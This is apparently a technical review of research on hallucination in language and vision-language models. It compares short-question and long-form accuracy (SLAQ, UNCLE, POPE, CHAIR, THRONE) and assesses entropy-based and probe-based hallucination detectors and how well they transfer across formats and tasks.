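In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing burden of handling several requests. Another possibility is that the later questions were harder, since the language model that wrote them might have started with basic facts and moved on to details.

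The researchers don't report accuracy at each position when the same questions are asked separately, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Their other results suggest that difficulty did vary. Most models scored no more than 50% on the short questions overall. If the questions were equally difficult at every position, models would probably have done better on the first fact inside a long answer than on the same fact asked alone, which would be odd if longer prompts make recall harder. Shuffling the order of the five requests would show which explanation is right.

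Correct answers and errors also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three errors in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum, in which one answer influences the next. But runs would appear even without that influence, because some topics are easier than others.

For example, suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each fact right on half of the topics and a 20% chance on the other half. Within a topic, whether it gets one fact right does not affect its chance of getting the next one right.

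| What came just before | Next fact right in SLAQ | Next fact right in this example |
|---|---|---|
| An error | 30% | 33% |
| A correct fact | 45% | 50% |
| Four correct facts | 57% | 60% |
| Three errors | 24% | About 25% |

The example closely matches the published results, and its split between easy and hard topics is realistic because SLAQ deliberately combines popular and obscure pages. A long run of correct answers may just mean that the topic is easy. This doesn't rule out momentum, but the runs aren't good evidence for it.

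Inserting an error into a text can test momentum directly. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. They then altered the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The table gives the share of claims that their automatic verifier found supported.

| Part of the biography | Original opening | Altered opening |
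|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted error had almost no effect on the rest of the text. Zhao and colleagues also measured whether errors occurred close together in unaltered biographies. They subtracted each biography's error rate to remove most of the effect of some subjects being harder than others. The correlation between errors in adjacent claims was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart.

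But a wrong birth date is fairly harmless compared with describing the wrong person. Past errors do seem to affect later performance in some other tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that Gemma3 12B could keep carrying out simple steps for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and therefore fewer of its own mistakes. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of past errors in this line of work doesn't depend on model size but disappears when models reason before answering. These tasks involve looking up values and adding numbers, so the results may not apply to recalling facts.

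### Do larger models show the same gap?

SLAQ includes no model above 12 billion parameters. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design with ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It pairs about 4,000 requests for long answers with more than 20,000 short questions on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. An example of a long-answer request is one for an introduction to *The Godfather* that includes its director, cast, release date and awards. The prompts also include an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model isn't sure of.

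The main accuracy score is the number of correct facts divided by the number of facts stated with certainty. Nine of the ten models scored higher on short questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest gap, at 11 points, but its scores are inconsistent because they imply that it knew about 87% of the facts in the short test and 75% in the long one. These figures should be identical, because the researchers determined what each model knew by asking the short questions five times. The scores of the six models in the table don't have this problem.

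| Model | Short answers | Long answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 76.9% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.2% | 70.2% | 5.0 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.9% | 66.3% | 6.6 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 68.9% | 63.2% | 5.7 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.3% | 58.0% | 5.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 52.7% | 6.1 points |

The gap is about the same for strong and weak models, and all six rank in the same order in both formats. Across all ten models in UNCLE, the rank correlation between short and long accuracy is about 0.98, though these models differ widely in ability, which makes their order easier to reproduce. The correlation in HalluLens was only about 0.62, but there the models chose which claims to make in their long answers. The UNCLE result is still good evidence that scores can transfer well when both tests cover the same facts.

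A fact counted as known if the model got it right in at least one of five short trials. GPT-4 stated 95% of its known facts correctly in short answers and 87% in long ones, but some of that difference could come from the definition, which favors the short format. When a fact wasn't known, no model expressed uncertainty more than 6% of the time in either format, despite the instruction to do so. Eight of the ten models did so more often in short answers than in long ones.

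No 2026 study seems to compare frontier models' answers to single questions with their longer answers about the same facts. Calderon and colleagues tested much more recent models than SLAQ or UNCLE did, but only on short answers. It is therefore unclear whether the 5–7 point gap in UNCLE persists in newer models, or whether reasoning before a long answer reduces it.

### When the model chooses the facts

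SLAQ and UNCLE both tell the model which facts to include. In an ordinary biography, the model can leave out a fact that it would get wrong if asked directly.

How much the model can leave out depends partly on the length of the text. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were supported. At about 500 words, 90.5% were. To test whether the longer context caused the drop, they had the model write a career section of fixed length after another section of varying length. Lengthening the first section from about 100 to 400 words reduced accuracy in the career section by only 0.24 points.

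Zhao and colleagues then compared 400-word texts about one part of a person's life with texts of the same length split between two parts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when each text covered one part and 88.3% when each covered both. They conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and has to include less certain ones as it writes more about the same part. The differences are small and come from a single model, but they fit this explanation better than one based on accumulated errors or longer context.

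This could also explain why closed-question scores predict accuracy much better in UNCLE than in HalluLens. A request that specifies which facts to include tests the same facts as the short questions, while accuracy on an open request also depends on which facts the model includes. A model that can't correctly answer many questions about a person could still write an accurate 100-word biography by leaving out the facts it would get wrong, but it would be more likely to make errors if the user asked for 500 words or for a particular date.

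## What do image-description models show about the two kinds of test?

Pictures allow a much cleaner comparison between closed questions and free text than biographies do. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can answer "Is there a clock in the image?" or mention a clock unprompted while describing a room. Both test faithfulness to the same picture, which shows whether the clock is there, so only the format differs. Most of this research concerns object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that isn't there. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concentrates on objects in captions because they have the clearest correct answers.

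### POPE and CHAIR

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, the standard yes/no test. POPE has six questions about each of 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object. Three questions are about objects in the picture and three are about absent ones. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of objects in the picture that get a "yes").

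A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The closest counterpart to the hallucination rate in relation extraction is the share of absent objects that get a "yes". Papers rarely report this false-yes rate, but because half the questions concern absent objects, we can calculate it:

false-yes rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The rate of wrong "yes" answers depends heavily on which absent objects the questions mention. POPE has a random set, a "popular" set of objects that are common in COCO, and an "adversarial" set of objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of a question about skis for a snowboarding scene. InstructBLIP, the best model that Li and colleagues tested, wrongly answered "yes" for about 16% of the random objects, 31% of the popular ones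 and 45% of the adversarial ones.

CHAIR, the usual measure for descriptions, comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One caption in "Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the picture has no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is hallucinated, so its CHAIRi is 33%, and the caption counts as one error in CHAIRs. A program finds the objects by using a list of synonyms to match the caption's words to the 80 COCO categories. An object counts as present if annotators labeled it in the picture or mentioned it in their own captions.

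CHAIR scores change with the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words and CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. They argue that POPE is more stable, since LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in their main POPE test. Its F1 was stable because it stayed close to 66.7%, the score a model gets by answering "yes" to every question.

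### What THRONE found

In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether progress on yes/no questions had carried over to descriptions. They had 11 models, each built on a language model with about 7 billion parameters, describe 5,000 COCO images in detail. They then used three sizes of Flan-T5, a text-only language model, to judge whether each description implied that each of COCO's 80 object types was in the picture. They asked each question in three wordings, which gave nine answers per object, and counted a verdict only when all nine agreed.

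This method avoids some of CHAIR's mistakes. CHAIR's word matching treats the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair. If a description says a fruit display would appeal to customers, CHAIR counts a hallucinated person. Kaul and colleagues estimated from a human check of 165 descriptions that 4.3% of THRONE's judgments were wrong, compared with 8.8% of CHAIR's. Many of THRONE's errors came from COCO's definitions, such as counting computer monitors as TVs.

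Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between THRONE and POPE scores was 0.2. The correlation between THRONE and POPE-C, a version of POPE that covers all 80 objects for every image, was 0.4. With so few models, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.7. The result is therefore weak evidence against a close link, and it doesn't show that models with fewer errors of one kind tend to make more of the other.

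Kaul and colleagues nevertheless write that the two are "often anti-correlated". Their main evidence is three pairs of older and newer models, where the newer model generally did better on POPE but worse on THRONE. These appear to be the pairs in the table, judging by the model names. The figures are the precision of the descriptions, averaged over object types, on COCO and a second dataset, Objects365.

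| Older and newer model | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter-v2 and v2.1 | 68.2% → 67.4% | 48.9% → 48.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 | 79.9% → 77.6% | 49.9% → 51.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.3 and v1.5 | 79.9% → 69.9% | 52.6% → 53.9% |

Only LLaVA got much worse on COCO. On Objects365, none of the newer models did noticeably worse by this measure, although LLaVA's precision fell from 57.6% to 54.0% when all objects are pooled. The LLaVA pair also shows how a POPE score can rise without better descriptions. LLaVA-v1.3 had 58% precision and 98% recall on POPE, so it answered "yes" for most absent objects. A model like this can gain a lot on POPE by answering "no" more often, which needn't change its descriptions.

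Kaul and colleagues tried one intervention, on the two LLaVA models, and it improved the models' scores on both kinds of test. They trained the models to list which objects were present, roughly where they were, and which objects were absent, before responding to the prompt. The precision of the descriptions rose from 79.9% to 86.2% for v1.3 and from 69.9% to 86.1% for v1.5. POPE F1 rose from 73.0% to 82.8% for v1.3 and from 86.1% to 86.7% for v1.5.

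### Asking a model about its own description

Comparing models can't show whether a single model contradicts itself about the same object. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested this by asking models about objects they had mentioned in their own captions, and found little contradiction. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 of its objects, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034, or 93%. However, InstructBLIP's captions averaged only about eight words in these tests, and captions that short can include few doubtful objects.

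Later studies used longer descriptions. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 detailed descriptions, extracted the objects mentioned and asked the model whether each one was in the picture. It answered "no" about 10% of the time. Three object-detection programs also tended to give the objects that got a "no" a lower chance of being in the picture, so many of those answers were probably right.

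In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model only about objects that it had hallucinated in its own descriptions. In one case, it described a clock on the wall and then correctly denied that there was one. Removing every object that the model rejected lowered CHAIRs from 49.0% to 36.0% and CHAIRi from 14.3% to 9.3%. For CHAIRi to fall that far, the model must have rejected about 39% of its hallucinated objects and said "yes" to the other 61%.

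This test can't show how useful the check would be in practice, because a model that answered "no" to everything would have brought CHAIR down to zero. We can make a rough estimate by combining the two studies, since both tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 images. For the table, we assume that Sun and colleagues' 10% also applies to the descriptions Chen and colleagues used.

| Per 1,000 objects mentioned | Model says "no" | Model says "yes" | Total |
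|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 55 | 88 | 143 |
| Really in the picture | 45 | 812 | 857 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

On these figures, the model rejects a hallucinated object about seven times as often as a real one, so its answers do help distinguish the two. But deleting everything it rejects would remove almost as many real objects as hallucinated ones. The estimate is crude because Sun and colleagues asked about any kind of object, while CHAIR covers only 80 kinds.

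Asking again only about errors in the descriptions also makes the yes/no format look better than it is. Even if the two formats were equally accurate but made different mistakes, the model would correct some of its descriptions when questioned, because the researchers had selected cases in which the description was wrong. A fair comparison would also start from false "yes" answers and check whether the descriptions mention those objects. Kaul and colleagues show one such case, in which LLaVA-v1.5 wrongly said that a picture contained a traffic light, although it hadn't mentioned one when asked what was happening in the picture.

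### Do language habits explain the gap?

Sun et al. and Chen et al. both think models rely more on common word patterns and less on the picture as a description gets longer. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", a model is likely to write "fork" whether or not the picture contains one. This is less likely to happen when the model answers a question about a single object.

The fork example comes from Rohrbach and colleagues, who compared captioning errors with the predictions of two other models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the text-only model would also have made. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the hallucinated objects in each image were among the ten most common in COCO, which also suggests that the models default to common objects.

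Sun and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They took a caption LLaVA had written and recalculated the probability of each word without the image. Many of the probabilities hardly changed. But the paper illustrates this with a single image, and words such as "the" depend little on any picture. The earlier words in the caption also carry information about the image, since LLaVA generated them with the image as input.

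In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) measured how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image as it named each object. About 28% of the objects in the group with the least attention were hallucinated, compared with about 9–12% in groups with more. This fits the theory, but in *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) warn that such trends can vanish or reverse after accounting for a word's position and for repeated objects. If attention falls and errors rise toward the end of a description, low attention and errors will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Errors could rise toward the end because the model names the most obvious objects first, much as GPT-4o seemed to use its most reliable facts first in biographies.

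Language habits affect short answers too, so they can't by themselves explain why the formats differ. In an example from *NoLan* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-13B is shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs and answers "seven", as it does without the image. Xia, Wang and Li (2026), in *SDCD*, attribute hallucination partly to vision. When they cut images into patches and shuffled them, the model became more confident that absent objects were present. They conclude that it relies too much on local texture, as when a pillow with a fur-like pattern leads it to report a cat.

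Part of the gap may instead come from the questions, because some models are biased toward one answer. In Xia and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL had a precision of 98% but a recall of 65% on random POPE questions, so it answered "no" for about a third of the objects that were there. A model with this bias would reject some of the objects in its own descriptions, even if it recognized them equally well in both tasks. The number of objects could also matter. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models hallucinated more when they had to handle several objects at once, as they do in a description.

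The choice of absent objects also has a large effect. LLaVA-v1.5 had a false-yes rate of about 20% on POPE. Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80 objects for every image, and their precision and recall figures imply a rate of no more than about 5%. Most absent objects are easy to rule out, like a giraffe in a kitchen. Yet precision fell from 82% to 59%, because absent objects greatly outnumber present ones. Compared with asking about every object, POPE therefore exaggerates hallucination as measured by the false-yes rate but understates it as measured by precision.

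### Do POPE and CHAIR improve together?

Several 2026 papers report both scores for methods meant to reduce hallucination. Jana and colleagues tested five methods on two models without retraining the models. VCD, an older method, penalizes words that remain likely when noise is added to the image. VDD-None penalizes words that the model would also predict without the image. PAI does the same and also strengthens attention to the image. SPIN suppresses parts of the model that attend little to the image. BRACS, Jana and colleagues' own method, adjusts the model's internal state only when attention to the image is low. The table shows results when the model chooses the most probable word at each step. It omits VCD because the paper gives VCD's caption scores only for words sampled at random from the likely ones. The false-yes rates are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 on the adversarial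 questions.

| Model and method | POPE F1 | False-yes rate | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 83.6% | 8% | 47.8% |
| with VDD-None | 85.6% | 32% | 56.8% |
| with PAI | 85.3% | 34% | 44.3% |
| with SPIN | 84.2% | 8% | 43.2% |
| with BRACS | 86.4% | 13% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, unchanged | 83.4% | 7% | 46.6% |
| with VDD-None | 85.8% | 9% | 41.4% |
| with PAI | 85.3% | 11% | 49.0% |
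| with SPIN | 83.5% | 7% | 31.0% |
| with BRACS | 85.8% | 9% | 40.8% |

POPE F1 rose in all eight cases, while CHAIRs improved in six and got worse in two. The size of one change is a poor predictor of the size of the other. For example, SPIN produced the largest improvement in Qwen's descriptions but almost no change in its POPE F1.

The false-yes rates show why F1 is a poor measure of hallucination here. None of the methods noticeably reduced false "yes" answers to the adversarial questions, and some increased them greatly. F1 rose because the methods made the models say "yes" more often, and the unchanged models had missed about a quarter of the objects that were present. With VDD-None, LLaVA hallucinated more in both formats even though its F1 improved.

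Xia and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Their method, SDCD, penalizes words that remain likely after the image is shuffled. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced CHAIRs from 55.6% to 18.6%, but the false-yes rate on adversarial questions stayed at about 15%. VCD raised F1 but also raised CHAIRs slightly, to 57.0%. In Jana and colleagues' tests on the same model, VCD instead lowered F1 slightly, from 83.6% to 83.2%, and improved CHAIRs from 56.6% to 49.2%. The direction of an effect can therefore depend on the setup.

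Chen and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-13B to favor its more faithful descriptions. CHAIRs dropped from 44.8% to 5.4%, while POPE F1 rose only from 86.7% to 87.3%. Part of the large drop may have come from the training reward, which, much like CHAIR, used a synonym list to compare the objects in a description with COCO's labels. They also found that training the 7B model on descriptions by Qwen3-VL, a stronger model, lowered its POPE F1 and increased hallucination in its descriptions, perhaps because it learned to mention details it couldn't detect.

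The three papers give both scores for 17 combinations of model and method, counting the results in the table and Jana and colleagues' results for VCD. POPE F1 and CHAIRs both improved in 13 of them. In three others, F1 rose but CHAIRs got worse, so a researcher with only the POPE scores would have missed all three failures. In the remaining one, Jana and colleagues' test of VCD on LLaVA, F1 fell but CHAIRs improved. Published methods are mostly successful ones, so the two tests probably agree less often than these results suggest.

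Comparing scores between papers is even riskier. On COCO, unchanged LLaVA-1.5-7B averages about 79% POPE F1 in Xia and colleagues' paper and scores 85.9% in Chen and colleagues', a bigger difference than any of these methods made. Differences in how researchers extract the answer may contribute. Some search the generated text for "yes" or "no", while others compare the probabilities of particular tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* could not verify which approach produced any of the published baselines it surveyed.

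There are also reasons to expect different effects in the two formats. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a POPE answer is a single token, which gives little information to a method that responds to changes over many words. A model can also lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, so *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends also reporting F1 for captions. With SDCD, caption F1 fell from 72.2% to 70.7%. If that F1 uses the same object counts as CHAIRi, the share of real objects mentioned fell from about 64% to 57%.

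### What may not apply to text

It is unusually simple to check whether an object is in an image. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) annotated the output of newer models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and labeled inventions separately from mischaracterizations, misread text and wrong counts. CHAIR covers only invented objects. A false claim in a biography is often closer to a mischaracterization, such as naming the wrong state for a bus journey that did take place. The POPE and CHAIR results don't show whether yes/no questions would catch that kind of error as often as they catch invented objects.

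Most of the evidence also comes from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, two models from 2023 that don't reason at length before answering. A current model could check its description against the picture before showing it to the user, which might narrow or remove the gap.

The biggest difference is that an image-description model still has the image when it gets the follow-up question, so it can look again for the clock, just as a model that has summarized an article can reread the article. A model that has written a biography from memory has no source to check. If it has learned the wrong birthplace for Kirkaldy, it is likely to give the same wrong answer to a direct question, and the explanation based on fading attention to an image doesn't apply.

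## Do hallucination detectors built on short answers work on long text?

A detector with no source to check can use the model's uncertainty or its internal activations. Researchers developed both kinds of detector mainly on short trivia answers. Both still do better than guessing on long text, but uncertainty measures become much less accurate, and activation probes work best when their training data include long text.

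### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure is token entropy, which Snel and Oh used to study hallucinated passages. If *p* is the probability of each possible next token, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. If a model has written "Kirkaldy was born in" and gives "Baltimore" 80% and "Gloucester" 20%, the entropy is 0.50.

Token entropy can also be high when the model is only choosing between two ways of saying the same thing. Semantic entropy is meant to avoid this. Suppose we ask a model ten times where Kirkaldy was born. It answers "Baltimore" five times, "Baltimore, Maryland" twice, "She was born in Baltimore" once and "Gloucester, Virginia" twice. The entropy of these four wordings is 1.22. A second model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This puts eight answers in a Baltimore group and two in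 a Gloucester group, and the entropy of the two groups is 0.50.

Grouping answers by meaning produces something like a short list of labels, and the entropy measures how spread out the answers are across them. Unlike the label list in relation extraction, this list comes from the model's own answers, so the correct label may be missing. If the model wrongly answers "Gloucester" all ten times, the entropy is zero and the detector misses the error.

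The method stops working if we sample ten whole biographies. Two biographies imply each other only if they contain the same facts. Suppose there are 20 true facts a biography could include, and the model includes each one independently with a 50% chance. Two fully accurate biographies then have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the same facts. Ten accurate biographies would almost certainly form ten groups, which gives the maximum entropy of 2.30, the same score that ten invented biographies would get.

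Researchers therefore apply semantic entropy to smaller pieces of the text. *SeSE* (2025) describes a version by Farquhar and colleagues that splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and asks the model those questions. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. For the false claim that Kirkaldy refused to give up her seat in North Carolina, one question might be "In which state did this happen?" If the model answers "Virginia" six times and "North Carolina" four times, the entropy is 0.67. But if the question is "What did Kirkaldy do in 1944?", several answers could be true. *IUQ* (2026), which also turns claims into short questions, explicitly treats generation as a classification problem.

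Obeso and colleagues used a different adaptation, in which they cut the text off just before a name or date, sampled ten short continuations and grouped those by meaning. This is simpler, but a sentence beginning "Kirkaldy was born in" can continue with "Baltimore" or "1917". Both are true, yet they fall into different groups, which raises the entropy.

### Training a probe

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

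*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights come from training on examples labeled as correct or hallucinated. Uncertainty measures don't need labeled examples.

Obeso and colleagues' probes read a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Only part of a false phrase may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so during training the researchers gradually shifted the emphasis from every token in a labeled phrase to the one with the highest score. They also trained a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which makes small adjustments to the language model and so can change what the model writes.

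A probe doesn't depend on how many other true things the model could have written. But it can learn features that happen to accompany errors in its training data, such as topic or answer length, and these may be useless on other data.

### The same detectors on trivia and long text

Obeso and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on trivia questions from TriviaQA and on two sources of long text. LongFact prompts ask for detailed factual responses, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations that were not used to train the probes. For the long responses, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labeled names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or not. The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

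| Detector | TriviaQA | LongFact | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Anyone using trivia results to choose between token entropy and the linear probe would have picked token entropy, which is much worse on long text. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 10% of correct items, token entropy caught 86% of the wrong trivia answers but only 29% of the hallucinated details in LongFact. The linear probe caught 76% of the wrong trivia answers and 59% of the hallucinated details.

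The pattern was similar for Llama-3.3-70B. The AUC of token entropy fell from 0.84 on TriviaQA to 0.71 on LongFact, and that of the linear probe fell from 0.95 to 0.87. Asking the models directly whether they had hallucinated gave AUCs of 0.81–0.89 for trivia and 0.58–0.68 for sentences in long responses.

Some of these drops may come from how the researchers built the tests. For TriviaQA, they kept only questions that the model got right on all five tries or wrong on all five. This removed questions the model gets right only some of the time, where it can be highly uncertain even when its answer is correct. The long responses had no such filter, so the trivia test was probably easier.

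The labels for long text are also noisier, since they matched a human's in only 84% of 50 checked cases. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a share *m* of the details labeled as hallucinated are actually correct, that these mistakes are random, and that the other labels are right. Then

measured AUC = (1 − *m*) × true AUC + *m* × 0.5

If *m* were about 15%, this noise alone would lower the linear probe's score from 0.92 to 0.85, but it would lower token entropy's score only to 0.87, well above the observed 0.74. Noise could explain token entropy's whole decline only if about 45% of the hallucination labels were wrong, which seems unlikely. Noisy labels could therefore account for the probe's decline but probably not for most of token entropy's.

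### Probes trained on only one format

The probes in the table were trained on a mixture of long and short responses, so their results don't test transfer. In a separate experiment, Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either TriviaQA or LongFact alone. The probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUC of the trivia-trained probes on trivia, but the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 AUC lower than the others on long text, even with more trivia examples.

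If the long-text probes scored about 0.85 on LongFact, as they did in the main experiment, the trivia probes scored about 0.75. Token entropy, which needs no training, scored almost the same as the trivia probes.

Format may not explain the whole gap. A long response adds many labeled details to the training data and a trivia answer adds only one, so the long-text probes probably learned from far more labels for the same number of examples. Their training labels also came from the same process that was later used to grade them, so they could have learned some of its mistakes. The experiment covered only one model, and the size of the gap may differ for others.

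A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used a separate "observer" model, which reads a source, a question and a finished response without writing anything. They averaged the observer's hidden states over the response and trained a linear probe to predict whether the response contained anything the source didn't support. This method works even when the hidden states of the model that wrote the response are unavailable.

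RAGTruth, the annotated collection that Snel and Oh also used, contains summaries, answers based on documents, and descriptions of structured data. When trained on 15,090 of its responses, the probe reached AUCs of 0.88–0.89 on new RAGTruth responses with four observers. Probes trained on at least 100,000 short question-and-answer examples reached only 0.64–0.72.

The probes in this comparison differ in more than the length of their training examples. The short-answer probes used a different layer and had no limit on their complexity. They scored 0.08 to 0.21 lower than RAGTruth probes that also had no such limit. The short answers also came without a source, so the probes learned about factuality, while the test measured faithfulness to a source.

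*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that probes that predict an error before the model answers are most reliable when the possible answers are short and constrained. On longer and more complex tasks, they fall further behind detectors that can use the answer.

### Moving to a different task

Probes can also fail when the answers stay short but the task changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked fairly well on another, but AUC dropped sharply for most other pairs of datasets.

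A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Azizian and colleagues found a similarity below 0.5 between the probes for most pairs of tasks, which they call near-orthogonal. The term is loose, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in their 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The similarity between two probes explained just 35% of the variation in how well they transferred.

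*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also found near-orthogonal directions for different tasks. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary cosine similarity can mislead because it gives every dimension equal weight, although hidden states hardly vary along most of them. For example, two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but they rank examples almost identically if the second number in the hidden state is almost constant.

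Ying and colleagues therefore weight the dimensions by how the hidden states vary in the test data. In their experiments, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, versus 56% for the ordinary similarity. But the weighted similarity is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is close to a measure of transfer itself and doesn't explain why some probes transfer and others don't.

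They also report better transfer than Azizian and colleagues did. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. These probes did little better than chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each of them.

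Azizian and colleagues had found that training on several tasks did not solve the problem, but this is compatible with Ying and colleagues' result. In their main test, Azizian and colleagues left the test task out of the training data. When they included it, the combined probe was only slightly worse than one trained on that task alone. Both studies suggest that a single probe can cover many tasks if it trains on all of them, but this doesn't mean it will work on a task it has never seen. Ying and colleagues also used mostly prepared true and false statements, which may be easier to separate than a model's own plausible mistakes.

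Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. In some early layers, the AUC was close to 0, meaning the probes consistently rated true statements as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. So a probe's failure to transfer at one layer doesn't show that the model lacks a more general signal.

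### Shortcuts in the data

A detector can score well by recognizing which task a text was written for. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in the RAGTruth dataset. Annotators had marked hallucinations in about 86% of Llama-2-7B's descriptions of structured data, but in 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every description of structured data and nothing else has an AUC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal workings, scored 0.73 overall, but 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions.

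Dubanowska and colleagues then trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. A linear probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering examples did no better, at 0.51, so the differences between RAGTruth's three tasks can't fully explain the low scores.

This seems to conflict with Obeso and colleagues' finding that probes trained on long text work well on short answers. But Obeso and colleagues labeled individual names and dates, while Dubanowska and colleagues labeled whole responses. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes were also weak to begin with, scoring AUCs of 0.64–0.69 on the separate RAGTruth tasks.

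The design of the probe probably matters too, because Rathmayr and colleagues got much better transfer from the same training data. On HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated responses, their probes scored 0.84–0.94 for question answering, but lower for dialogue (0.68–0.80) and summaries (0.64–0.70). They also compared probe designs, and got AUCs of 0.73–0.80 by averaging a middle layer over the whole response and 0.63–0.70 by reading one token near the end.

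Their RAGTruth scores depend only slightly on task type. The best observer's AUC was 0.89 with the three tasks pooled and 0.86 when computed for each task and then averaged. The poor transfer to summaries is harder to explain, because RAGTruth also contains summaries. Evidently, a detector can fail on a new dataset even when the task is nominally the same.

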